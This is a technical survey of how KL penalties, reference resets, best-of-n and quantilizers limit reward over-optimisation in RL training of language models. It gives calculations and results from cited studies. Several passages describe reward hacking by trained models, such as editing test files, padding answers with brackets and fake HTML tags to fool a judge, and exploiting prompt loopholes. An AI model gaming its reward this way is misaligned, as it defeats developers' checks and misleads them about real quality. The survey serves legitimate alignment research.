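An estimator can measure the KL correctly and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the log-ratio of each sampled answer and which answers the policy samples. If the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero, so the k1 term adds noise and applies no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient for a single choice, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

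A loss built from separate token terms has a further error when answers are many tokens long, because it leaves out the effect of an early token on the divergence of later ones. If a token leads to a continuation that the reference model would rarely produce, the penalty for that token should include part of the later divergence, but in such a loss it doesn't.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the practical consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with λ between 0.05 and 1:

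| Estimator and place | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best test scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every λ |
| k3 in the loss | That of a reversed KL for each token | Stable, lower test scores |

At λ = 0.05, using the k1 estimator in the reward outperformed using the k3 estimator in the loss. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. These runs calculated the reward by comparing responses with known answers, so the results show which version trains well but provide little evidence about which best prevents over-optimisation.

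GRPO popularised using k3 in the loss, which changes what is penalised. KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over the policy's answers and is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference rarely gives. The reversed form, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's answers and is large when the policy makes them much less likely. According to *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the reversed form encourages the policy to cover everything the reference does, while the usual form encourages it to concentrate where the reference has high probability.

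The two penalties can differ greatly in how well they limit exploits. Tang and Munos also give the optimum under the reversed penalty, π(y) = λπ_ref(y)/(μ − R(y)), where μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example at λ = 1, this gives the exploit a probability of 80%, against 11% under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty mainly discourages the loss of old behaviour and barely discourages the new behaviour itself. GRPO's penalty matches it exactly only when an answer is a single token, so the 80% figure does not carry over to long answers. Still, a "KL penalty" in a GRPO configuration may not give the same protection as the usual formula.

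### Fixing λ or fixing the distance

With a fixed λ, the final distance depends on how training happens to go. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust λ after each measurement:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

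new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e).

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" raises the penalty coefficient λ when the policy's KL divergence from the original model is above a target, and lowers it when the divergence is below. Each adjustment changes λ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The paper set targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, but used fixed λ values of 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarisation tasks.

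A KL target guards better against an exploit with an unexpectedly high score. If the controller held the KL at 0.49 nats in the three-answer example, the exploit's probability could never exceed about 13%, whatever its reward. This protection is weaker in practice because the program averages the KL over many prompts, so a policy can stay on target overall while changing completely on a few of them. The controller also adjusts λ slowly, so the policy may move far from the reference model before λ catches up. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run with an adaptive λ, starting at 0.05, that began to lose reward halfway through. By then the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

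Developers can also watch the KL curve for signs of failure. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Resetting the reference

In long runs, the penalty can nearly stop learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term came to dominate the loss and that policy updates shrank. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimiser. This resets the measured KL to zero, so the policy can make larger updates again.

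Resetting the reference also weakens the control. Suppose training reaches the optimum, resets the reference and reaches the new optimum. The second stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/λ) again, so the result is proportional to π_ref · exp(2R/λ), the same as a single run at λ/2. After k stages, it is the same as a single run at λ/k. In the three-answer example, one reset at λ = 1 raises the exploit's probability from 11% to 93%. The policy would be only 1.8 nats from the new reference but 6.2 nats from the original. Anyone who resets the reference should therefore keep logging the KL from the original, and a reset is a natural time to run held-out checks.

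In practice, stages rarely reach their optimum, and resets may have benefits that this calculation leaves out. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved RL on a summarisation task. They argue that resets steer training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the policy make little difference to the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

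### PPO's limit on each update

PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, and GRPO, which borrows from it, have another limit, called clipping, that is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. The GRPO objective in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) contains both. Clipping limits the ratio π/π_old used in the objective to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where π is the new policy and π_old is the policy just before the update. Once an answer's probability has moved that far in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't increase the clipped part of the objective in that update. The KL penalty measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref.

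Clipping keeps each update small but does not limit the total change over many updates, because π_old is updated along with the policy. With ε = 0.2, fifty updates that each raised an answer's probability by a fifth would make it about 9,000 times as likely.

Some papers use a KL term to limit how far each update moves the model. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the policy that generated the current samples. Without that term, training on sparse rewards collapsed. This is good evidence that the term stabilises updates, but it isn't evidence about whether a penalty measured from the starting model prevents over-optimisation.

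### Current practice

The penalty is still a standard part of training on human preferences. Bista's textbook includes it in the typical RLHF recipe, and Clay and colleagues put it in their general objective for RL on language models to guard against reward hacking and loss of fluency.

Developers of reasoning models often leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe, argues that the restriction "is not necessary" because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, whereas RLHF aims to adjust behaviour without moving far. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which removes one source of proxy error. Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and *Olmo 3* (2025) as recent examples of dropping the penalty for rule-based rewards, and say developers do so because it slows training and may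 not improve the result. They warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the score. In practice, the two kinds of reward can be mixed. The rewards for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoner included two measures of general answer quality alongside mathematics, code and instruction-following, and the model's KL from the reference grew gradually as the total reward rose.

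Several teams have compared runs with and without the penalty. In *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write GPU code, reward levelled off with λ = 0.001, and the team kept training stable by limiting the size of the gradient instead. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found hardly any difference for GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where average accuracy was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left out the penalty because the policy and a reference model did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs.

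The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stronger effect. In the second stage of training, a penalty with λ = 0.001 pulled the policy almost all the way back to the reference, and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The penalty's effect on the optimal policy does not explain this, because with a pass-or-fail reward, λ = 0.001 adds 1,000 to the log-odds of passing, which is effectively no restriction. The cause is more likely how the penalty acted during training. Skywork used k3 in the loss, and k3 becomes very large for tokens that the policy has made much rarer than they were in the reference, which may have contributed.

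Other results support keeping the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), runs without a penalty easily collapsed, and a λ of just 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained on images and text learned reasoning tasks faster without the penalty but later began to decline, and that the penalised version did better on general benchmarks. Shah and colleagues trained some models asynchronously, updating them on samples from policies several steps out of date. Runs that were unstable without a penalty became stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

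Most of these comparisons measured learning speed, stability or benchmark accuracy under rewards that were hard to exploit. They give developers with a reliable answer checker good reason to try training without the penalty. They are much less useful to developers whose reward comes from a learned model or a judge, who need to know whether the penalty keeps true quality from falling. That depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes, including how heavy-tailed they are.

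## When a KL penalty protects and when it does not

The KL penalty for making an answer more likely depends on how rare the answer was under the reference policy. Whether the penalty prevents over-optimisation therefore depends on how much proxy reward the rare, wrong answers receive. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this for rewards with no upper limit. Pass-or-fail rewards need a separate analysis because an exploit receives exactly the same reward as a genuine solution.

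### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error. V and X each have a distribution over the reference policy's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

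If the reward U is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. The proof constructs a policy that gives answers scoring above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t, for a chosen number c, and otherwise keeps probabilities in proportion. Those answers add at least c to the average reward. The KL is about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)), which shrinks towards zero as t rises because the logarithm grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy.

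The second premise is that true utility is light-tailed. The average of a light-tailed quantity can rise only by a limited amount for a given KL, and that limit shrinks to zero as the KL does. So if the error is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high reward, almost no KL and no more utility than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

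A single exploit shows the mechanism. If the reference policy gives it with probability 0.000001 and training raises that to 0.01, the KL is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

If the error adds 1,000 to that answer's reward, the average reward rises by 10. With λ = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.008. To cancel the gain, λ would have to be about 120.

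The next table repeats the calculation for exploits of different rarity. A one-in-a-million answer has an error of about 14 with an exponential tail, P(X > x) = e^(−x), and 1,000 with a power-law tail, P(X > x) = 1/x².

| Exploit's probability in the reference | KL of raising it to 1% | λ that cancels the gain, exponential tail | λ that cancels the gain, power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 nats | 4.4 | 20 |
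| 1 in 1 million | 0.082 nats | 1.7 | 120 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.151 nats | 1.4 | 2,100 |

The KL grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. Under the exponential tail the error does too, so with a λ of 5 the penalty outweighs the gain from each of the three exploits. Under the power law the error grows much faster, and for any λ there is an exploit rare enough that its gain exceeds the penalty. The formula for the optimal policy then fails, because its normalising constant Z is infinite at every λ.

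### Light tails and the problem of dependence

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for cases where utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. The utility of the optimal policy then grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so a weaker penalty is better and over-optimisation never occurs. They find the same difference between heavy and light tails when they replace the KL penalty with selection of answers above a reward threshold, so the problem with heavy tails is not specific to KL.

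Independence between error and utility is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. This is their preferred explanation for the clear over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' models, described earlier. A feature such as padding may give an answer a large error and also make the answer worse. Another possible explanation they raise is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

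The paper's counterexample shows how little the error needs to depend on utility for utility to stop improving. In it, utility is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Both are light-tailed, and the error averages zero at every level of utility. But nearly all the highest scores come from answers with utility between −1 and 1, because only those have error that can raise their scores. Utility approaches 1, because slightly better answers within that range still score higher. The paper gives the limit as 0, but utility stops improving in either case.

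In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined two kinds of dependence between utility and error. If the two are jointly normal and utility varies more than error, selecting for a higher proxy keeps raising utility, whatever their correlation. In their heavy-tailed case, large errors tend to occur where utility is low. With a 1/x² tail, average utility above a proxy threshold m falls roughly as 1/m², towards its minimum of zero. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, in which utility returns to the reference level. In this example, a lighter (though still heavy) tail makes utility fall faster, so tail weight alone does not determine the damage.

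### What open reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling on random tokens, where the plots were ambiguous. The Llama texts are better evidence because RL doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

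Sampling cannot find an exploit that occurs once in a million answers, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. For the same KL, a developer could instead keep only the best 1 in 600,000 of the model's ordinary answers, so a KL penalty would easily suppress this exploit.

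The evidence is reassuring but limited, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed total reward suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it. The risk is also uncertain, because the theorem shows that bad policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and KL, possibly with real gains in utility.

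They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed target. Once rewards are extreme, a policy can gain more by making its rare hacks more severe than by improving its ordinary answers, so it may use its KL budget on hacking while utility barely changes. A target still caps how often an exploit appears, as in the earlier three-answer example, but it doesn't guarantee that the other answers improve.

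A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by putting an upper limit on the reward. This is a sensible default for reward models and judges, because their extreme scores rarely mean anything. But it can distort training on tasks where extreme outcomes are real. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

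A reward of 0 or 1 has no tail, but this bound does not help a KL penalty distinguish an exploit from an honest solution. At the optimum, as explained earlier, two passing answers keep the odds they had in the reference policy, because the factor exp(1/λ) multiplies both probabilities and cancels. For a given exploit rate, the share of exploits among passing answers therefore depends on how often the reference policy solves the problem honestly. Suppose it uses the exploit with probability 0.001 on every prompt. On a prompt that it solves honestly 30% of the time, exploits make up 0.001/0.301, or 0.3%, of passing answers. On a prompt that it solves honestly once in 10,000 attempts, they make up 0.001/0.0011, or 91%. As λ falls, the pass rate approaches 100% on both prompts, even though most passing answers to the second are exploits.

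The penalty can still limit how often the policy passes the harder prompt. At λ = 0.2, the optimal policy passes the easier prompt 98% of the time and the harder one 14% of the time, and exploits are 13% of its answers to the harder prompt. At λ = 0.1, it passes the harder prompt 96% of the time, and exploits are 87% of its answers. The stronger penalty gives most of the benefit on the easier prompt and far fewer exploits on the harder one, but it also keeps correct answers to the harder prompt down to 1.3%.

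When an exploit exists, the most dangerous prompts to train on are therefore those the reference policy almost never solves. Leaving them out until the model improves may prevent more exploitation than adjusting λ. The pass rate can't identify these prompts because correct answers and exploits are both rare at the start, so someone has to read the few answers that pass.

### Why training may miss the optimum

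The more common kind of passing answer tends to become even more common during RL. In a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per answer, the log-odds between two passing answers a and b change at a rate proportional to (π(a) − π(b)) · (1 − J), where J is the current pass rate. This raises the exploit's share above 91% on the harder prompt and lowers it below 0.3% on the easier one. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer loop. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards a single outcome and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse.

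A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ideal is the reference policy with all failing answers removed and the others kept in their original proportions. If no setting of the network's parameters produces that distribution, the paper predicts qualitatively that a small λ pushes the policy towards a few answers that pass reliably. If this is right, those answers need not resemble the original mix of honest work and exploits.

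Reliability also matters because a model can learn to attempt honest solutions more often, but it cannot produce only the attempts that will turn out correct. Suppose that 99.9% of the reference's answers are honest attempts, which pass 90% of the time, and 0.1% are exploits, which always pass. If the policy could select individual answers, exploits would stay at 0.1% of passes. If it can only shift between the two strategies, the exploit's average reward is 0.1 higher, so its odds rise by a factor of exp(0.1/λ). At λ = 0.01, that factor is 22,000, and exploits become 96% of all answers.

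The reversed KL penalty, which some GRPO implementations approximate, would not prevent this. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that if one strategy gets at least Δ more reward than every other, the others together keep a share of at most λ(1 − ν)/Δ, where ν is the best strategy's share in the reference. With the same numbers, honest attempts keep a share of at most 10%.

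Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but one network answers them all. A model that learns to edit the test file on hard problems may start doing so on easy ones, where the formula predicts almost no cheating.

### Small KL with large changes in behaviour

The reference policy only approximates something that developers trust, such as the people whose text it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. Suppose that a trusted person never takes some harmful action. A model that imitates the person takes it with probability 0.005, because the model is slightly uncertain about what the person would do, and the RL policy does the same. The policy's KL from the model is zero and the person's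 KL from the model is about 0.005 nats, but the policy's KL from the person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues then prove a stronger result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable account of how people behave. One such account is that people act normally until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximises reward. No past data count against this account, so its weight depends on the length of the shortest program that expresses it. A policy that acts this way therefore has a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit does not depend on how long the policy acts or how well the people behaved. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

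Language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and Cohen and colleagues regard current systems as too weak to show this exact failure. But they found that an RL agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B exploited the model's tendency to keep some probability on simple behaviour, a result they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose a reference policy that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute one in practice. They don't recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure, because a limit on that distance would fail even if the reference policy were a perfect imitation.

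On long tasks, a small KL per step can add up to a large change in behaviour. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps per task and edits the test file with probability 0.001 at each step. If training raises this probability to 0.02, the KL per step is only 0.04 nats, but the chance of at least one edit during a task rises from 10% to 87%. The KL for the whole task is about 4 nats. A developer who logs only the average per step or per token could easily overlook the change.

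Small changes in a policy's actions can also accumulate through the environment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of diabetes patients, in which the proxy reward overweighted the cost of insulin. When a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range.

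### Penalising the states a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, the average of π/π_ref − 1 over what the policy does. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² is much larger than KL when the policy does things that the reference almost never does.

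They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r > 0 under the reference policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

This gives the penalty √χ² a coefficient of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. In the earlier example of the one-in-a-million exploit, if true utility has a variance of 1, the exploit's error adds another 1 to the variance of the proxy reward, so r is about 0.71 and the coefficient is 1. If the exploit's probability rises to 1%, χ² is about 100 and the penalty is 10, which cancels the gain in reward. A KL penalty with the same coefficient would subtract 0.08.

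In practice, a developer cannot count on knowing the right coefficient. A sample of 10,000 reference answers would probably not contain the exploit, so the developer would estimate a correlation near 1 and set the penalty close to zero. The guarantee depends on accurate estimates of σ and r, and those estimates depend on the rare answers that contain the exploit.

The experiments covered five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

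| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

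All the penalties prevented the collapse seen without one. For glucose control, penalties on actions alone brought no improvement over the reference, while penalties on states and actions did. Most of that improvement came from including states, since KL on states and actions reached −48.9, almost as good as χ². For the language model, χ² beat KL by 0.13, but the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27, so the evidence for switching to χ² is weak there. Penalising actions alone is equivalent to penalising states and actions for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they did not train any such agents.

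Measuring occupancy also takes more work, because it requires training a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference's. Errors in that network become errors in the penalty.

### Restricting answers, gradients and update directions

Distance from the starting policy is a rough guide to where a reward model is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, model the accurate region directly. They train the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in its own training data. During RL, tokens that this prediction does not support get the lowest possible value, and the rest keep their normal value.

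Dai and colleagues' reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers, but on only 58.1% when the answers were unsupported. In tests with proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, their method kept gold reward rising at KL distances where policies under an ordinary KL penalty had begun to over-optimise. They note that the method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that prompts unlike the reward model's data may have no supported answers. The method also cannot correct the reward model's errors on supported answers, where about a quarter of the comparisons were wrong.

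Ackermann and colleagues, whose work on resetting the reference came up earlier, replace the distance limit with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. They attribute the benefit of resets to flatter regions, and this penalty steers training towards those regions more directly. Their proof that it helps assumes continuous actions, not text. Estimating the penalty requires a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters, which raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. This is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

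They trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, with either a fixed rule or a small language model as the judge, and measured true accuracy on test problems:

| Model and reward | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
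| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is some of the clearest evidence that a KL penalty can protect true quality. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended far below its starting score. In the smaller model's judge runs, the policy won undeserved reward by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. With the rule-based reward, which was sound, the KL penalty gave no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points. The gradient penalty did best in every row, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a wrong answer that lies on a broad, flat peak.

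The gradient penalty did much worse in a later test by another team. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured true reward with the loophole removed. Every run had a KL penalty with λ = 0.001. Under ordinary RL, true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. We would expect this from such a weak KL penalty, given the pass-or-fail analysis. With the gradient penalty added, true reward was 0.39 after one pass but still zero after two.

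Deng and colleagues' own method starts with a few supervised training steps on clean data and finds the main directions in which those steps change the model's weights. During RL, it discards the part of each gradient that lies outside these directions. True reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. With only one permitted direction, the proxy reward did not saturate within 400 steps. Runs with five or ten directions showed no hacking for the first 200 steps.

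These preliminary results come from one model and one loophole, and none of the runs used a stronger KL penalty for comparison. The method also requires clean training examples that already point towards the intended skill. A developer who has such examples can try the method with little effort, but has good reason to test it on their own reward before relying on it, because the gradient penalty collapsed in this test after succeeding in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

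## Limiting the amount of optimisation

A KL penalty changes what the policy is trained to maximise. A developer can instead leave the reward unchanged and optimise less. This requires measuring how much the policy has been optimised, and the available measures each leave different things uncontrolled.

### What a developer can cap

| Quantity | What a cap limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Update steps | The length of the run | How far each step moves the policy |
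| Learning rate | The size of each step | The total over many steps |
| Passes over the prompts | Memorisation of particular prompts | Shortcuts that work on any prompt |
| KL from the reference | The average change in answer probabilities | Which answers changed |
| Proxy gain | The score itself | Whether the improvement is real |
| n in best-of-n | How much more likely any answer can become | Exploits that the reference already gives often |

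Training steps are the easiest measure of optimisation to count. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, the distance d = √KL grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On the example curve used earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a run that stops after half the steps needed to reach the peak gets 85% of the peak gain, while a run that takes twice the steps needed keeps 61%. When the location of the peak is uncertain, it's therefore better to stop too early than too late.

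A step budget set for one model doesn't transfer well to another. Gao and colleagues found that, after the same number of steps, their 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far in KL from its starting point than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Scaling down the reward doesn't have the same effect as lowering the learning rate, because Adam, the optimiser they used, largely cancels out changes in the scale of the loss.

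A limit of one pass over the prompts may also be too loose. In Deng and colleagues' loophole experiment, true reward had fallen to less than half its peak by the end of the first pass. A cap on proxy gain transfers between RL and best-of-n better than a KL cap does, but it stops a policy that is really improving just as readily as one that is exploiting the proxy.

### The n-times bound

Unlike the other caps, best-of-n guarantees that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, whatever its proxy reward. It can return only an answer that appears among its n samples, and an answer with probability p under the reference policy appears there with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. For n = 16, an exploit with a probability of 0.0001 is therefore returned at most 0.16% of the time, even if the reward model gives it a very high score.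 The same bound holds for a family of exploits if p is their total probability.

Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer, assuming no two answers have the same score. It is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer and G is the share that score strictly lower. An exploit therefore comes close to the limit of becoming n times more likely only if it outscores nearly all other answers. At n = 16, a rare answer with a middling score becomes about 2,000 times less likely than under the reference policy.

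Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely, but a KL cap does not guarantee this limit. Another policy with the same KL as best-of-16, about 1.84 nats, could raise an exploit's probability from 0.01% to 26% while keeping the relative odds of all other answers unchanged. That is a 2,600-fold increase, compared with at most 16-fold under best-of-16. If no answer becomes more than n times as likely, however, the KL cannot exceed log n.

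The n-times bound is useful only if the reference policy rarely produces the exploit. If the reference already produces it 5% of the time, best-of-16 can return it 56% of the time. The bound also weakens when a developer trains the policy to imitate its own selected answers and then selects again, because the second selection starts from the new policy. With perfect imitation, the exploit that began with a probability of 0.0001 could reach 2.5% after two rounds of best-of-16 and 34% after three. The bound weakens in a similar way when an agent picks the best of 16 actions at every step. Over ten steps, the bound for the whole sequence is 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, which gives no protection. Selecting among 16 complete attempts at the task instead keeps the bound at 16.

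The bound also shows how errors in a reward model grow with n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two reference answers is better. Call this disagreement rate ε. Without ties, the best of n beats a fresh reference answer on proxy score with probability n/(n + 1). Since selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, disagreements become at most n times as common, so the true win rate is at least

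n/(n + 1) − nε.

At ε = 0.01, this guarantee is strongest at n = 9, where the win rate is at least 81%. At n = 50, the guaranteed win rate is only 48%. If ε is above about 0.086, no n guarantees a win rate above one half. Many reward models disagree with their gold standard more often than that, so using them in practice depends on their errors being less harmful than the worst case.

Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible guarantee for win rate, up to constant factors. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that penalises making a response more than M times as probable as it is under the reference model, where the developer chooses M. The variant's guarantee doesn't get worse as the program draws more samples, so the developer can use more computing time without loosening the limit.

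### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more direct way to limit optimisation in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, illustrates the problem with a trading agent that makes money regardless of whether it crashes the market. Taylor's method, the quantilizer, ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

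Suppose actions can cause some harm that the proxy doesn't measure, and that the average harm under the reference is at most k. The average under a quantilizer is then at most k/q, because it makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, but the quantilizer gets more proxy reward for the same bound. When the bound is 16k, the quantilizer's choices lie on average at the 97th percentile of proxy score, compared with the 94th for best-of-16. A program can approximate this quantilizer by drawing 1,600 answers and choosing at random among the 100 with the highest proxy scores.

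*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization when the developer knows only the average hidden cost under the reference. The result requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Without that limit, only imitating the reference has a guarantee, because a few hidden benefits could offset severe hidden costs in the reference's average, and a quantilizer might select the actions with those costs without the ones with the benefits.

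Carey also tested quantilizers on a driving task, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game, using recorded human play as the reference. The quantilizers beat an RL agent trained on the proxy in all three. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, where it learned from about 38 of 3,835 recordings. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. They had to learn the top fraction from limited recordings, and the theory doesn't cover errors in that step.

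### Early stopping compared with a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty and early stopping produce equally good policies at the same KL. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, a proxy of the same size and several penalty strengths. Gold reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, but stopping an unpenalised run at that KL would have given the same gold reward.

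At any given KL, the policies trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the proxy but not on the gold model, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. This is why Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other RL experiments. They also mention that PPO's own limit on each update slows the growth of KL and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they do not know why.

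*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the equivalence it found between a KL penalty and early stopping may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training program. Readers asked about this when Leo Gao, the first author, presented the work on a forum. The authors replied that they had seen other settings without the equivalence, although it had also recurred in other environments. They had judged the equivalence from overlapping curves and had no data on how similar the penalised and early-stopped policies were.

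One reader argued that the policies must differ, since the proxy scored them differently, and that the equivalence should not hold for a very good proxy. Such a proxy would agree with the gold model, so a policy with a higher proxy score at the same KL would also have a higher gold score. leogao guessed that penalised runs need many more steps to reach a given KL and that the extra steps do "something weird", perhaps further exploitation that would disappear with better reward models.

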